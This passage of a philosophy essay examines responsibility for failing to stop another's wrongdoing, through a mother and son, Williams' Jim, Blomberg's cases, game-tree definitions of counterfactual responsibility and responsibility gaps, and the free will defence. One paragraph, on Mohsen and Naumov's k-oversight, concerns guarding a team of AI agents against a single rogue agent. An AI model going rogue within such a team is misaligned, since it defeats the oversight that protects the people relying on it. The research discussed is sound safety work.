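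McIntyre's and Fischer's tests can give different results in less serious cases. For example, a guest at an insect-themed dinner declines fried crickets without much feeling either way. To accept, she would have had to look at them more closely, and then revulsion would have overwhelmed her. McIntyre doubts that she is responsible for not eating them, but Fischer thinks she is, because revulsion played no part in her refusal.

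None of these disputes affects the mother in the garden, who would have stopped her son if she had decided to. But they show that her beliefs and her abilities matter in different ways. If she wrongly thinks a shout would stop him, she is in John's position. If she wrongly but reasonably thinks a locked gate keeps her from reaching him, she could have saved the window but does not deserve blame for failing to do so.

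### What it would have cost

John seems so callous partly because he expected the rescue to take little effort. Suppose instead that there are no sharks, but he knows that saving the child would exhaust him so badly that he would probably drown. We would admire him for going in, but few people would blame him for staying on the beach, even though he has the knowledge and the opportunity to save the child.

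How much a person should be willing to risk depends on what is at stake. If the mother were on a balcony and could reach her son in time only by jumping and probably breaking her leg, she could reasonably let him break the window. Refusing to jump would be harder to justify if he were about to drop a paving stone on a baby. In the original story she needs only to raise her voice, so she cannot claim that stopping him was too difficult or dangerous.

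### Whose job it was

Suppose the forest ranger and a hiker next to him each have dry matches and a full tank of petrol. Both see the fire coming and know how to stop it without any risk. If both do nothing, we mainly blame the ranger, since fighting fires is his job and the hiker might reasonably have left it to him. Similarly, Sam had a duty that his friends did not, because he had promised to look after Freddy.

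But a person can have a duty to act without having a job or having made a promise. John has no connection with the drowning child, but most people would say he ought to try to save it. When a life is at stake and saving it is easy, whoever is there has a duty to help. A broken window matters much less, so a passer-by who watches the boy throw the stone may only be unneighbourly. People expect more of the mother because he is her son.

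### Jim and Pedro

Consequentialists do not think it matters whose job it was to intervene. They judge an act only by how good or bad the resulting state of the world is, and a broken window is equally bad whoever breaks it or lets it break. In his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams argues that consequentialists must accept what he calls negative responsibility, which means that people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they bring about. On this view, the mother who could have called out is as responsible for the broken window as if she had thrown the stone.

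In Williams's best-known example, Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people, picked at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of killing one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. The prisoners are begging Jim to accept.

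A consequentialist will say that Jim should obviously shoot. Williams denies that this is obvious, though he does not argue that it is wrong. He thinks consequentialists overlook the idea that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, which he connects with integrity.

If Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him, "You could have prevented it." Williams allows that this may make Jim responsible in some sense, but denies that Jim would have made the deaths happen. Jim could have done that only by making Pedro shoot, and a refusal does not make anyone shoot. If the captain claimed that Jim had left him with no alternative, he would be lying. Treating the shooting as something Jim does to the world through Pedro ignores Pedro's own intentions.

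A consequentialist can reply that this does not help the nineteen people Jim could have saved, and that Jim would be letting them die out of squeamishness. Williams answers that to accept this charge, Jim would have to treat his horror at shooting an innocent person as just an unpleasant experience, like seasickness. Jim sees the horror as an expression of his belief that shooting would be wrong. That belief may be mistaken, but calling him squeamish does not show that it is.

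Consequentialists have a better answer. They can say that negative responsibility concerns what Jim should take into account when he decides, not how much to blame him afterwards. Williams says he uses "responsible" in a fairly modest sense of this kind, and he notes that Smart dismissed talk of "the responsibility" for an outcome as metaphysical nonsense. For a consequentialist, blaming someone is another act with good or bad effects, and it may well do more good to blame Pedro than Jim. Separating the two questions makes negative responsibility easier to accept, but it leaves open whether the mother *deserves* blame. The doctrine implies only that she should have given the window as much weight as if she had been about to break it herself.

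Williams's objection does little to excuse her in any case. She only has to call out, while Jim can prevent the massacre only by killing someone. Williams also doubts that anyone would think it adequate for Jim to say that the matter was none of his business.

### A free act in between

The mother may still say that her son decided to throw the stone, so the window is his responsibility, not hers. Criminal law in the English-speaking world has a similar idea, called the autonomy doctrine. As the legal scholar Glanville Williams describes it, a person who starts a dangerous or criminal plan will often be responsible for what happens if nobody else intervenes. But if someone else then acts, the newcomer becomes responsible instead, as long as he is old enough, of sound mind, fully aware of what he is doing, and not under pressure that the first person created. The newcomer's free act breaks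 "the moral connection" between the first person's conduct and the harm.

Blomberg thinks this may be good law but rejects it as an account of moral responsibility. He compares two cases. In Lone Killer, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He aims a gun at Mouzone, knowing that he has an 80 per cent chance of killing him, pulls the trigger and kills him.

In Testimony, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Omar thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth to get Mouzone killed, and again knows that he has an 80 per cent chance of success. Omar wants revenge, and although he could resist the desire, he freely decides to kill Mouzone and shoots him.

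Blomberg argues that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both cases. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People directly control only their own decisions and bodily movements. Stringer directly controls his finger in Lone Killer, and his lips and tongue in Testimony.
2. He is blameworthy for each of these movements, because he makes it intending and expecting that Mouzone will die as a result.
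3. If a person is blameworthy for a movement for this reason, and it causes the result in roughly the way he intended and expected, he is also blameworthy for the result.
4. In both cases, Stringer's movement causes Mouzone's death in roughly the way he intended and expected.
5. Therefore Stringer can be fully blameworthy for the killing in both cases.

The third step assumes that people can be to blame for things partly outside their control, since a bird might have flown into the path of the bullet. Philosophers who deny this will say that in both cases Stringer is to blame only for what he tried to do.

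A defender of the autonomy doctrine will object that Omar, unlike a bullet, chooses freely, and that his choice separates Stringer from the killing. Blomberg replies by changing the story so that Stringer uses fabricated evidence to frame an innocent Mouzone. Many people would then hold Stringer responsible for the killing, and an American court could convict him of instigating murder. But Stringer wants the same result whether he lies or tells the truth, and he may be just as able to predict it. Blomberg therefore sees no reason why telling the truth should excuse him if he is to blame when he lies. The law may have grounds for treating the cases differently, because courts can rarely be sure what a person who merely told the truth foresaw.

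The defender might answer that Omar is less free when Stringer has deceived him. This may be a reason to blame Omar less, but it does not explain why we should blame Stringer more.

Other critics say that nobody can cause another person's free decision. Blomberg replies with a case in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison causes Mouzone's death, but if he withholds the antidote, it does. Similarly, it can be up to Omar whether Stringer's words lead to a killing, but if he lets them, they are still a cause of it. Blomberg uses the poisoning only to make this point about causes, but Omar is also a controller in that case, because he could save Mouzone and chooses not to.

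### Letting someone else do it

Blomberg sets aside people who merely let others act, but much of his argument also applies to the mother. She directly controls whether she calls out. She knows what she is doing and why it matters, and nobody has tampered with her values. The idle mother bears the neighbour no grudge, but that does not excuse her, because for Blomberg an act can be blameworthy if it shows indifference or a lack of concern.

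Stringer's words to Omar are wrong because of what he intends them to bring about, but there is normally nothing wrong with standing still in one's own garden. To show that she has done wrong, we first have to establish that she had a duty to do something else.

The argument also requires that her standing still caused the window to break. If omissions can be causes, hers seems to be one, because the boy would have put the stone down if she had called out. Someone who denies that omissions can be causes could use Fischer's account instead, which depends on whether the window would have survived if she had acted.

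Her intentions also matter, because Blomberg's principle covers results that a person both intends and foresees. The vengeful mother meets both conditions, since she lets her son break the window because she wants it broken. The idle mother foresees that he will break it but doesn't care whether he does, so she meets only the second condition. Carolina Sartorio's principle, which Blomberg adapted, requires only that the person foresee the result. Under Sartorio's principle, both mothers can be responsible for the broken window, although the vengeful one seems more blameworthy.

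The difference is clearer if we turn Stringer into a passive controller. Suppose Omar wrongly believes that Mouzone is a murderer and sets out to kill him. Stringer knows the truth and could send Omar home with one sentence, but he says nothing because he wants Mouzone dead. He did not create Omar's mistake, but he is relying on it to get Mouzone killed, and it is hard to see why he should be much less to blame than if he had created it. If he says nothing only because he is watching a match and cannot be bothered, he is still badly at fault, since a life is at stake, but he is not trying to have anyone killed.

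Some people are still responsible when they fail to prevent someone else's free act, because preventing such acts is their job. Blomberg mentions Lamar, an inept bodyguard who falls asleep at his post and so lets someone kill Mouzone. Lamar cannot defend himself by saying that the killer acted freely, since his job was to protect Mouzone from people who freely decide to kill him.

Blomberg also briefly discusses a doctor who negligently fails to tell a colleague that a treatment for premature babies has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment and harms a baby. Blomberg blames the doctor for the colleague's act as well as for the harm, so he seems to allow that people can be to blame for what others do because they failed to act. But the colleague did not know about the side effect, so the example is weaker evidence about someone who lets another person do what that person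 knows is wrong.

The son's choice therefore does not relieve his mother of responsibility if she had a duty to stop him. If she had no such duty, his choice may be a good reason to blame him alone, but she also would not have been to blame for failing to stop a falling branch from breaking the window.

### No fixed amount of blame

In 1985, Michael Zimmerman argued that one person's blame need not reduce another's, and Blomberg agrees. On this view, even if the mother is to blame, her son can be just as much to blame as he would have been without her. Zimmerman thought we are prone to assume otherwise because we talk about people "sharing" responsibility, which suggests a pie that gives each person a smaller slice when more people are involved.

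Suppose an assassin fires a bullet that is enough to kill his victim, and a second assassin independently fires an equally deadly bullet that strikes at the same moment. It would be absurd for the first to claim that the second assassin's shot makes him only half responsible for the death. He did exactly what he would have done alone, with the same intention and the same effect.

The case is less clear if it takes both bullets to kill the victim. One might say that each assassin is then less responsible, since neither bullet would have been enough. Zimmerman disagreed, pointing out that no bullet is ever enough by itself, since there must at least be no wall in its way. But even if each assassin is less responsible, this is not because the other has taken some of the blame, since it would be equally true if the second bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf and went off.

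The neighbour's anger does not have to add up to a fixed total. She can be as angry with the boy as if he had been alone, and angry with his mother as well. The pie may seem a natural picture because compensation does have a fixed total. The neighbour has lost one window, so if the mother pays half the cost, the boy owes only the other half.

The mother and her son need not be equally to blame. She may be less to blame because she did not intend the damage, or more to blame because she is an adult. Her presence can also affect how much blame he deserves if it changes something about him. For example, if he saw her watching and took her silence for permission, he would have a partial excuse. But if he did not know she was there, he is just as much to blame as if she had been out.

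### Whether she may tell him off

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being responsible from being *held* responsible, which involves other people responding to someone in ways such as praise or blame. So the boy may deserve blame even if his mother is not the right person to blame him.

When she tells him off, he might well say, "You could have stopped me." If there is no fixed amount of blame, her fault doesn't reduce his, so his reply is better taken as a complaint about her than as an excuse. He means that she has something to answer for too, and perhaps that she should do so before she criticises him. The same words may be fair from one person and outrageous from another. The relatives of the dead can fairly tell Jim that he could have prevented the massacre, but Pedro can't, since he could have prevented it himself by not shooting.

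How much right the mother has to blame her son depends on why she did not intervene. If she did not know what he was doing, and had no reason to know, she can blame him as freely as anyone else. The same is true if she had a good reason to hold back, such as respect for his right to make his own choices, because then she has done nothing wrong.

The vengeful mother is in the worst position to blame her son, because she wanted the window broken and any indignation would be a pretence. She resembles Russell's covert controller, who complains about conduct he secretly arranged, though she only welcomed what her son did.

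The idle mother may sincerely believe that her son should not have thrown the stone. But she cared no more about the neighbour's window than he did, so it is hypocritical of her to criticise him for his indifference. Her criticism would be less hypocritical if she also admitted that she should not have let him throw it.

She also has a reason to speak that a passer-by who watched would not have. She is bringing the boy up, and if she said nothing because she was embarrassed about her own part, he might conclude that nobody minded. She can explain why what he did was wrong and send him to apologise without acting as though she were the injured party. The neighbour may blame them both, because she did nothing wrong and has lost a window.

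## A formal test: who could have prevented the outcome

The case against the mother began with the claim that she could have stopped her son. Logicians and computer scientists make such claims exact by treating a situation as a game in which agents move in turn. The game is a tree in which one agent chooses a branch at each fork and each tip is an outcome. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi 2023) gives two definitions of responsibility for such games.

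An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if it happened and at some point she had a strategy that would have prevented it, whatever the other agents did. This turns the principle of alternative possibilities into a definition. Papers in this field often credit the principle to Frankfurt, who named it in order to reject it. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) does note in a footnote that he constructed examples against it.

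An agent is *responsible for seeing to* an outcome if she could guarantee it from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last chance that it would not happen. *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) uses the example of a careless doctor to explain why the agent must keep that ability. The doctor has a certain cure for a patient who will otherwise die within a week. She does nothing for six days, then treats him, and he recovers. She removed the last chance of his dying, but he might have died on any of the first six days, so she is not responsible for seeing to his survival.

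In symbols, let φ be a statement about the outcome, such as "the window is broken", and let win(a, φ) be the set of points in the game from which agent a can guarantee that φ will be true at the end. To find this set, work backwards from the tips:

1. Every outcome in which φ is true belongs to win(a, φ).
2. A point where a moves belongs if at least one of her options leads to a point that belongs.
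3. A point where someone else moves belongs only if all of that agent's options lead to points that belong.

The definitions for an outcome w, in slightly simplified notation, are then:

- **C(a, φ)**, or "a is counterfactually responsible for φ": φ is true in w, and at least one point on the path to w belongs to win(a, not-φ).
- **S(a, φ)**, or "a is responsible for seeing to φ": every point on the path to w belongs to win(a, φ), and a made the move that first ruled out not-φ.

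### The window as a tree

The calculations for the window and for Frankfurt's Jones use Shi's definitions but do not come from her paper.

The son moves first. If he refrains, the game ends with the window intact. If he starts to throw, his mother either blocks him, which also leaves the window intact, or lets him throw, and the window breaks. The table shows what each of them could guarantee at each point on the path where he starts to throw and she lets him.

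| Point on the path | Son: intact window | Mother: intact window | Son: broken window | Mother: broken window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, son to move | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Throw begun, mother to move | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Window broken | No | No | Yes | Yes |

At the start, the son could have guaranteed that the window stayed intact by not throwing. His mother could have guaranteed it too, by planning to block any throw, and she could still have done so once he had begun. The window broke, so both are counterfactually responsible.

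Neither the son nor his mother is responsible for seeing to it that the window broke, because neither could guarantee from the start that it would. It would break only if he tried to throw and she let him. She did remove the last chance of saving the window, but that isn't enough to make her responsible in this sense.

The definitions also give sensible results when the window survives. If the boy refrains, he sees to it that the window stays intact. His mother could have guaranteed the same thing but did not act. If he starts to throw and she blocks him, only she is responsible under either definition.

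### Jones and Black

In Frankfurt's case, Jones either votes for Gore at once or begins to choose Bush. If he begins to choose Bush, Black can either force him to vote for Gore or stand aside. Suppose Jones votes for Gore unprompted.

Jones had no strategy that would have prevented a vote for Gore. He could either vote for Gore or begin to choose Bush, which would have let Black decide the outcome. The start therefore does not belong to win(Jones, not-φ), where φ is "Jones votes for Gore". Neither does the only other point on the path, the outcome itself, because φ is true there. So Jones is not counterfactually responsible.

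Jones is responsible for seeing to it, however. At the start he could guarantee a vote for Gore by casting one, and he never lost that ability later on the path. Until he voted, a vote for Bush was still possible, since Black might have stood aside. Jones ruled that out by voting for Gore. Black is responsible on neither definition, because he could not have prevented the vote and did nothing to bring it about.

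So the two definitions match the two sides of the debate about Jones, who is not responsible under the principle of alternative possibilities but is responsible according to Frankfurt.

The match with Frankfurt depends on giving Black a choice, but Frankfurt allowed a machine to take Black's place. If the machine is certain to work, Jones votes for Gore in every outcome. Shi counts anything true in every outcome as trivial, like "1 + 1 = 2", so nobody is responsible for the vote on either definition. Jones becomes responsible again only if we change the statement to "Jones votes for Gore without being forced". He is responsible for that on both definitions because he could have prevented it by beginning to choose Bush. Robinson similarly held that Jones is directly responsible for deciding on his own.

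### A mother who could do either

The mother is close enough to block a throw, and also close enough to seize the boy's wrist and swing his arm if he refrains. The window tree leaves out this second option. If we add it, she moves last whatever he does.

The son can no longer guarantee that the window breaks or that it stays intact. If he throws, she can block him, and if he refrains, she can use his arm to break it. So when he throws and she does not intervene, he is neither counterfactually responsible for the broken window nor responsible for seeing to it. She is responsible on both definitions, because she could have ensured either outcome throughout and she made the last move when she let the window break.

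This may be tolerable if she is the vengeful mother, but the idle mother has the same physical options and therefore the same tree. It would be absurd to excuse her son because she could have swung his arm, when she would never have considered it. The problem arises because the test requires a strategy to work no matter what other agents do, and so treats every move open to someone as one she might make.

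It is better to judge each agent by all of her own options while holding fixed what the others would in fact have done. The son could then have saved the window by refraining, since his mother would have left him alone, and she could have saved it by blocking him. If we instead cut the moves that an agent certainly would not make, we would excuse the idle mother as well, because she certainly would not block the throw. Holding the others' actions fixed departs from Shi's definitions, but it fits the earlier conclusion that a power nobody would use does not excuse the person subject to it.

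### Responsibility for someone else's responsibility

Shi's own example is the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. By 2014 he had run out of appeals and petitioned for clemency. A state board could deny the petition, which would end the matter, or recommend clemency, which the Governor could then grant or refuse.

Suppose the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses. The Governor is counterfactually responsible for Beach staying in prison, because he could have released him. The Board isn't, since it could not guarantee his release. But the Board could have prevented the Governor from becoming responsible by denying the petition. The Board is therefore counterfactually responsible for the Governor's counterfactual responsibility, written C(Board, C(Governor, "Beach stays in prison")). Shi calls this *higher-order responsibility*.

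Being counterfactually responsible for another agent's responsibility need not involve blame. The Board could have spared the Governor this responsibility only by keeping Beach in prison on its own authority. Shi thinks the idea is useful when the agent directly responsible cannot properly be held to account, and gives the examples of young children and their guardians, and autonomous agents and their designers. In the original window tree, the mother is counterfactually responsible for her son's being responsible, because she could have blocked him. But he is also counterfactually responsible for hers, since she would not have been responsible if he had refrained, so the definition does not distinguish the guardian from the child.

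Shi also proves that no agent can be responsible for *seeing to* another's responsibility. For counterfactual responsibility, suppose a controller could guarantee throughout the game that someone else would be counterfactually responsible for a broken window. She could then guarantee throughout the game that the window would break. But the other person would be counterfactually responsible only if he could at some point have guaranteed that it would not break, which is impossible if she could always guarantee that it would. So a designer like Mele's Diana, who makes sure that a person will do a certain thing, cannot also make him counterfactually responsible for it.

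### When nobody is responsible

A *responsibility gap* is an outcome for which no agent is responsible. (Writers also use the term when the agent who would normally answer for something lacks moral agency, as a small child does, but the results here concern how people make decisions together.)

Shi proves that a game with only two agents has no gap if we count both kinds of responsibility. Someone must have made the move that settled the outcome. If that agent is not responsible for seeing to it, at some point on the path she could not guarantee it. In a two-agent game where both see every move, the other agent could have prevented the outcome at that point, and so is counterfactually responsible. In the garden, the mother settled that the window would break but could not guarantee this at the start, so her son must have been able to prevent it.

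With three agents, there can be a gap in responsibility. In December 2014, legislators introduced a bill to let the Governor grant clemency without the Board. Shi adds the Legislature to the game as the first to move. If the Legislature rejects the bill and the Board then denies the petition, nobody is responsible for Beach's staying in prison. The Board could not have guaranteed that he would stay there, because the Legislature might have bypassed it, and no one could have guaranteed his release. But the Legislature could have prevented the gap by passing the bill, since the Governor alone would then have been responsible for the result. The House approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor freed Beach that November.

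Responsibility for a gap is second-order responsibility, and there can be gaps at that level too. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, imagine factories A, B and C deciding in turn whether to dump 20 kg of a pollutant into a river, where 15 kg will kill the fish. If A dumps, B and C cannot save the fish, so neither is counterfactually responsible. A is not counterfactually responsible either, because if it had held back, B or C might have dumped instead. A also could not have ensured that someone would be responsible, since B could have dumped and produced another gap. A is only third-order responsible.

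That is an indirect way to describe a factory that poisoned a river. On Shi's other definition, A is responsible for seeing to it that the fish died, because A could guarantee their death from the start and its own move made it certain. Jiang and Naumov use only counterfactual responsibility, which makes gaps easier to find.

Shi proves that no gap remains once the order is at least one less than the number of possible outcomes. Jiang and Naumov prove a stronger result for cases in which each agent moves only once, in a fixed order, and knows the earlier moves. If n agents in such a case could have avoided the harm together, someone is always responsible at order n or lower.

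Closing a gap without higher orders of responsibility is harder. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, consider yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows the earlier moves. They prove that every outcome has someone counterfactually responsible for it if and only if every path passes through a point where one agent can guarantee either answer. They call such an agent a dictator. A dean who may decide a question herself or pass it to a committee is a dictator, and she stays responsible even if she lets the committee vote. In the original window tree, the mother is a dictator once her son starts to throw. But if he refrains, she never reaches that point, and nobody is counterfactually responsible for the intact window. The theorem does not hold for decisions with three possible answers.

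Checking whether a gap exists can also be hard. Shi's method is fast once the whole tree is drawn, but a tree for 30 agents with two options each has over a billion tips. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, show that if a short formula replaces the tree, checking for gaps is in a class of problems that computer scientists expect to have no efficient general solution. Allowing higher orders of responsibility makes the check even harder.

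### When several agents are responsible

Two agents are responsible for the broken window, which is the opposite of a gap. Jiang and Naumov call this *diffusion* of responsibility and consider it a defect, because each agent may leave the matter to the other and then blame the other for the result.

Mohsen and Naumov treat the same feature as a safeguard. They define an arrangement as having *k-oversight* if, for every harmful outcome, at least k agents are counterfactually responsible. The original window tree has two-oversight because the son and the mother could each have prevented its only harmful outcome. They prove that if any way of dividing up the choices achieves k-oversight, some way of dividing them among just k agents also does, and that a computer can find such a division efficiently when given the whole structure.

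The paper presents two-oversight as a defence against a single rogue agent in a team of AI agents. But two-oversight ensures only that some other agent can prevent the harm, not that it will, and in the window example the window broke even though two-oversight was in place.

Other researchers divide responsibility into shares. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) describe two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Braking would therefore have reduced the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib divide the difference, 0.88, by averaging how much each car's failure to brake adds to the risk when the other car brakes and when it doesn't.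 The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was more likely to stop if it braked.

The same method would give the mother and son half each, since either could have saved the window. These shares measure only how much each agent's choice raised the chance of the outcome. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, so the split only resembles the pie that Zimmerman rejected.

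### What the trees leave out

None of these trees represents duties. A passer-by who could have blocked the throw would have the same place in the tree as the mother, and so the same responsibility. Jiang and Naumov unintentionally illustrate this with a story about Naumov's uncle, who braked at a yellow light to obey the law. A lorry hit him from behind and broke his neck, though he recovered. Most people would first want to know why the lorry was so close, but in their model the uncle alone is responsible for the collision, because he could have avoided it by driving on and the lorry could not have stopped in time.

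The trees also don't show how difficult or dangerous an action is. Under the test, the mother would be just as responsible if she could have blocked her son only by jumping from a balcony.

Shi and Naumov assume that all the agents know the whole tree and every earlier move. This assumption excludes a mother indoors who does not know that her son is in the garden. Naumov and Tao show the problem of missing knowledge with an example in which Alice holds out a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks the wrong one. He had a winning strategy, which was to pick the other straw, but he could not know that. Naumov and Tao therefore require that an agent know how to prevent the outcome, with a special allowance for cases where any move would do. Shi and Naumov find that when agents lack such information, gaps may remain at every order.

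Two further limits concern what actually happens. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues) points out that most definitions make agents responsible only for events that occur. Under those definitions, if the boy throws and misses the window, neither he nor his mother is responsible, although both took the same risk. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lesperance) distinguishes strategic responsibility from responsibility for helping to cause an event. On that distinction, the mother's power to prevent the damage does not determine whether she helped to cause it.

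## Leaving others free as a reason not to intervene

The mother may tell the neighbour that she could have stopped her son, but that the choice was his to make. A game tree can show that she could have saved the window, but not whether she had a good reason to leave the matter to him.

She might mean that her son had a right to choose, even wrongly, and that stopping him would have violated it. She might instead mean that choosing for himself was good for him or would teach him something, or that it wasn't her place to stop him. It would be wrong for her to intervene if he had that right or she lacked the authority. The value of choosing for oneself is only a reason to hold back, which she has to weigh against the damage.

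Two milder cases also help test these defences. In one, the boy is gluing a model aeroplane's wings on upside down. In the other, he is thirty and about to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant, which his mother rightly expects to fail. She could stop him because the bank still requires her signature on his account.

### A right to do wrong

In 1981, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that people can have a moral right to do something morally wrong. One of his examples is a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity. We may think badly of him and still believe that nobody may take his money and donate it. His right means that others must not interfere, even though his meanness is still unacceptable.

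Some philosophers find the idea of a right to do wrong contradictory. Edmundson (2010) describes a common view that a moral right to do something includes moral permission to do it, which would rule out such a right. The dispute is partly about the word "right", since someone who holds this view can still agree that nobody should force the lottery winner to give.

According to a Pomona College outline of Waldron's article, he also made the stronger claim that, given the nature of rights, there *must* be a right to do wrong. Herstein (2012), in *Defending the Right to Do Wrong*, bases such rights on autonomy, arguing that people need some protected freedom to choose wrongly if they are to run their own lives and decide what kind of person to be. Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, replies that they could do this by choosing among permissible acts, some of which are better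 than others. For instance, a lottery winner who had to give something could still choose between giving a little and giving nearly everything. Bolinger traces our belief in a right to do wrong to caution about interfering. If she is correct, the belief gives a controller less reason to hold back when the controller is sure that an act is wrong and could easily prevent it.

*Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of Pomona College course notes, reports a student's objection that Waldron has established only a right against *some kinds* of interference. The objection seems right about the aeroplane. The boy may build it as he likes, and his mother shouldn't snatch it from him, but she can tell him that the wings are upside down. His right is strongest with the restaurant, because the money and the life are his own. She may argue with him at length, but she should not withhold her signature.

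She cannot justify letting the boy break the window by appealing to a right to do wrong. The lottery winner keeps money that no other particular person has a right to, but the window belongs to the neighbour. If the boy had a right to break it without interference, the neighbour would have no right to protect it.

### What an unprevented choice is worth

The Pomona notes say that a right choice loses some of its value if the wrong one is impossible. This is not obvious, since the boy seemed to deserve credit for putting the stone down even when his mother was ready to catch his wrist. Perhaps what matters is that he decides for himself and believes the decision is his.

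A child also learns from mistakes, which may be a good reason to let the boy finish his aeroplane and find out that it won't fly. The restaurant would be an expensive lesson, and his mother might reasonably doubt that it was worth his savings. If she still signs, her reason is probably that it is his life, not that he will learn from it.

If he learns by breaking the window, the neighbour is left with the damage. He might learn as much if his mother caught his wrist and asked him what he thought he was doing.

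### Whether it was her place

A controller may also lack the authority to use her power, whatever the other person is entitled to do. A passer-by who leans over the fence to correct the boy's aeroplane is meddling, but the boy's mother would not be. Once her son is thirty, she no longer has the authority to run his finances, even if the bank's rules still give her the power. Leaving that power unused may not be enough. A republican would say that she dominates him as long as she could refuse to sign, so she should ask the bank to take her name off the account.

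People need much less authority to stop someone from harming others than to interfere for other reasons. A stranger may shout at a boy who is about to throw a stone, and could also grab him if he were aiming at a baby. A parent has more authority than a stranger, so the boy's mother can hardly say that she had no right to intervene.

### A God who does not intervene

Religious believers have long defended God in a similar way. If God is all-powerful and wholly good, it is hard to see why there is any evil, including wrongdoing. A traditional answer is that God leaves people free, and that they, not he, are responsible for how they use their freedom. God cannot use ignorance, danger or exhaustion as an excuse, so his case is a severe test of whether respect for freedom is a good enough reason not to intervene.

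In *Evil and Omnipotence*, Mackie (1955) asks why God did not make people who always freely choose the good. He argues that because it is logically possible for a person to freely choose the good once, it is also possible for them to do so every time. God therefore had a better option than creating either automata or people who sometimes go wrong. If someone replies that freedom requires some wrong choices, Mackie suspects that they mean randomness, and he asks why random choices would be valuable.

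Mackie also asked why God does not leave people alone when they will rightly and step in when they begin to will wrongly. Such a God would act like Frankfurt's Black, but with better aims. If Frankfurt is right, people who never began to go wrong would still deserve full credit for their choices. God would control some of the choices of the others.

If God could step in like this but never does, Mackie thinks the only explanation is that the freedom of a wrong choice outweighs its wrongness. He finds this utterly at odds with what believers say about sin. They could say instead that God has made people so free that he *cannot* control them, but then he is no longer all-powerful. Mackie suggests that an all-powerful being could give other beings independent powers and afterwards lack unlimited power himself. A God who had done that would no longer be a controller, just as the mother is no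 longer one once the bank has removed her name.

### Plantinga's free will defence

Plantinga (1965), in *The Free Will Defence*, tries to show that belief in God is consistent with the existence of evil. The defence begins as follows:

1. A world with free creatures who do both good and evil, but more good, is more valuable than a world of near-automata who do right because they can't do otherwise.
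2. God can create free creatures, but he cannot cause them to do only what is right, because they would then not be doing it freely.
3. So if God creates creatures who are capable of moral good, they must also be capable of moral evil.
4. Some of the free creatures he created did wrong.

Plantinga replies that Mackie's first question is ambiguous. If Mackie is asking why God didn't *bring it about* that people always freely do right, Plantinga answers that doing so would be contradictory. If he is asking why God didn't create free people who, as it happens, always do right, Plantinga answers that whether they did right was up to them. God could give a man called Smith red hair and have him born in Stuttgart, but could not make him freely refrain from a wrong act.

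Mackie's supporter can answer that God knows in advance what each person would freely do, and so could have created only people who would never go wrong. Plantinga replies that every free person God could create may be someone who would do wrong at least once, in which case God could avoid all moral evil only by creating nobody free. He later developed this idea under the name "transworld depravity". He doesn't have to show that it is true. Adams (1985) explains in *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil* that a reason that would justify God in allowing evil only has to be possible and consistent with God and evil both existing. Otte writes in *Transworld Depravity and Unobtainable Worlds* that many philosophers regard the defence as conclusive.

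The defence assumes, however, that nobody can freely do what something has caused them to do. Adams, in *Middle Knowledge* (1973), points out that if compatibilists are right, God could presumably have caused a man named Curley to freely refuse a bribe. Bishop, in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defence* (1993), notes that God would only have to choose suitable laws and a suitable starting state for the universe, much as Mele's goddess designs a zygote.

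Plantinga is willing to let compatibilists keep the word "free". He can call free actions "unfettered" if they are also undetermined, and say that a world with unfettered good and evil is better than one with only fettered good. But this makes it harder to see why undetermined choices should be worth so much. Ekstrom argues in *God, Moral Requirements, and the Limits of Freedom* (2021) that people could have friendship, love, knowledge and growth of character without them.

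### What a decent state would do

Even if God cannot control free choices, he might prevent their effects. In 1978, the philosopher Steven Boër suggested that God could let people choose freely and use "coincidence miracles" to prevent the evil they intended. For example, a would-be murderer could freely pull the trigger, but the gun would jam.

Sterba (2019), in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?*, makes a more limited proposal. He accepts that God might respect people's freedom by letting them imagine a crime, intend it and take the first steps, or by letting them carry out minor wrongs. But he argues that God should stop a torturer just before the torture begins. Sterba compares God to a just state, which restricts the freedom of would-be attackers to protect that of their victims. Few people think the police destroy free will when they prevent an assault.

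His argument depends on three moral requirements, which are roughly:

- Prevent the seriously evil consequences of wrongdoing when you can easily do so without violating anyone's rights.
- Do not permit such consequences just to give people goods that they would morally prefer not to have. Someone who has the chance to console a rape victim, for example, would rather that the rape had never happened.
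- Do not permit them in order to provide goods that nobody has a right to, when there are countless acceptable ways of providing those goods.

People sometimes have to leave one victim unprotected to save several others, but Sterba argues that God would never be in this position. If an all-powerful and wholly good God existed, he would meet the three requirements, and the seriously evil consequences of wrongdoing would not occur. Since they do occur, Sterba concludes that there is no such God.

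### Replies to Sterba

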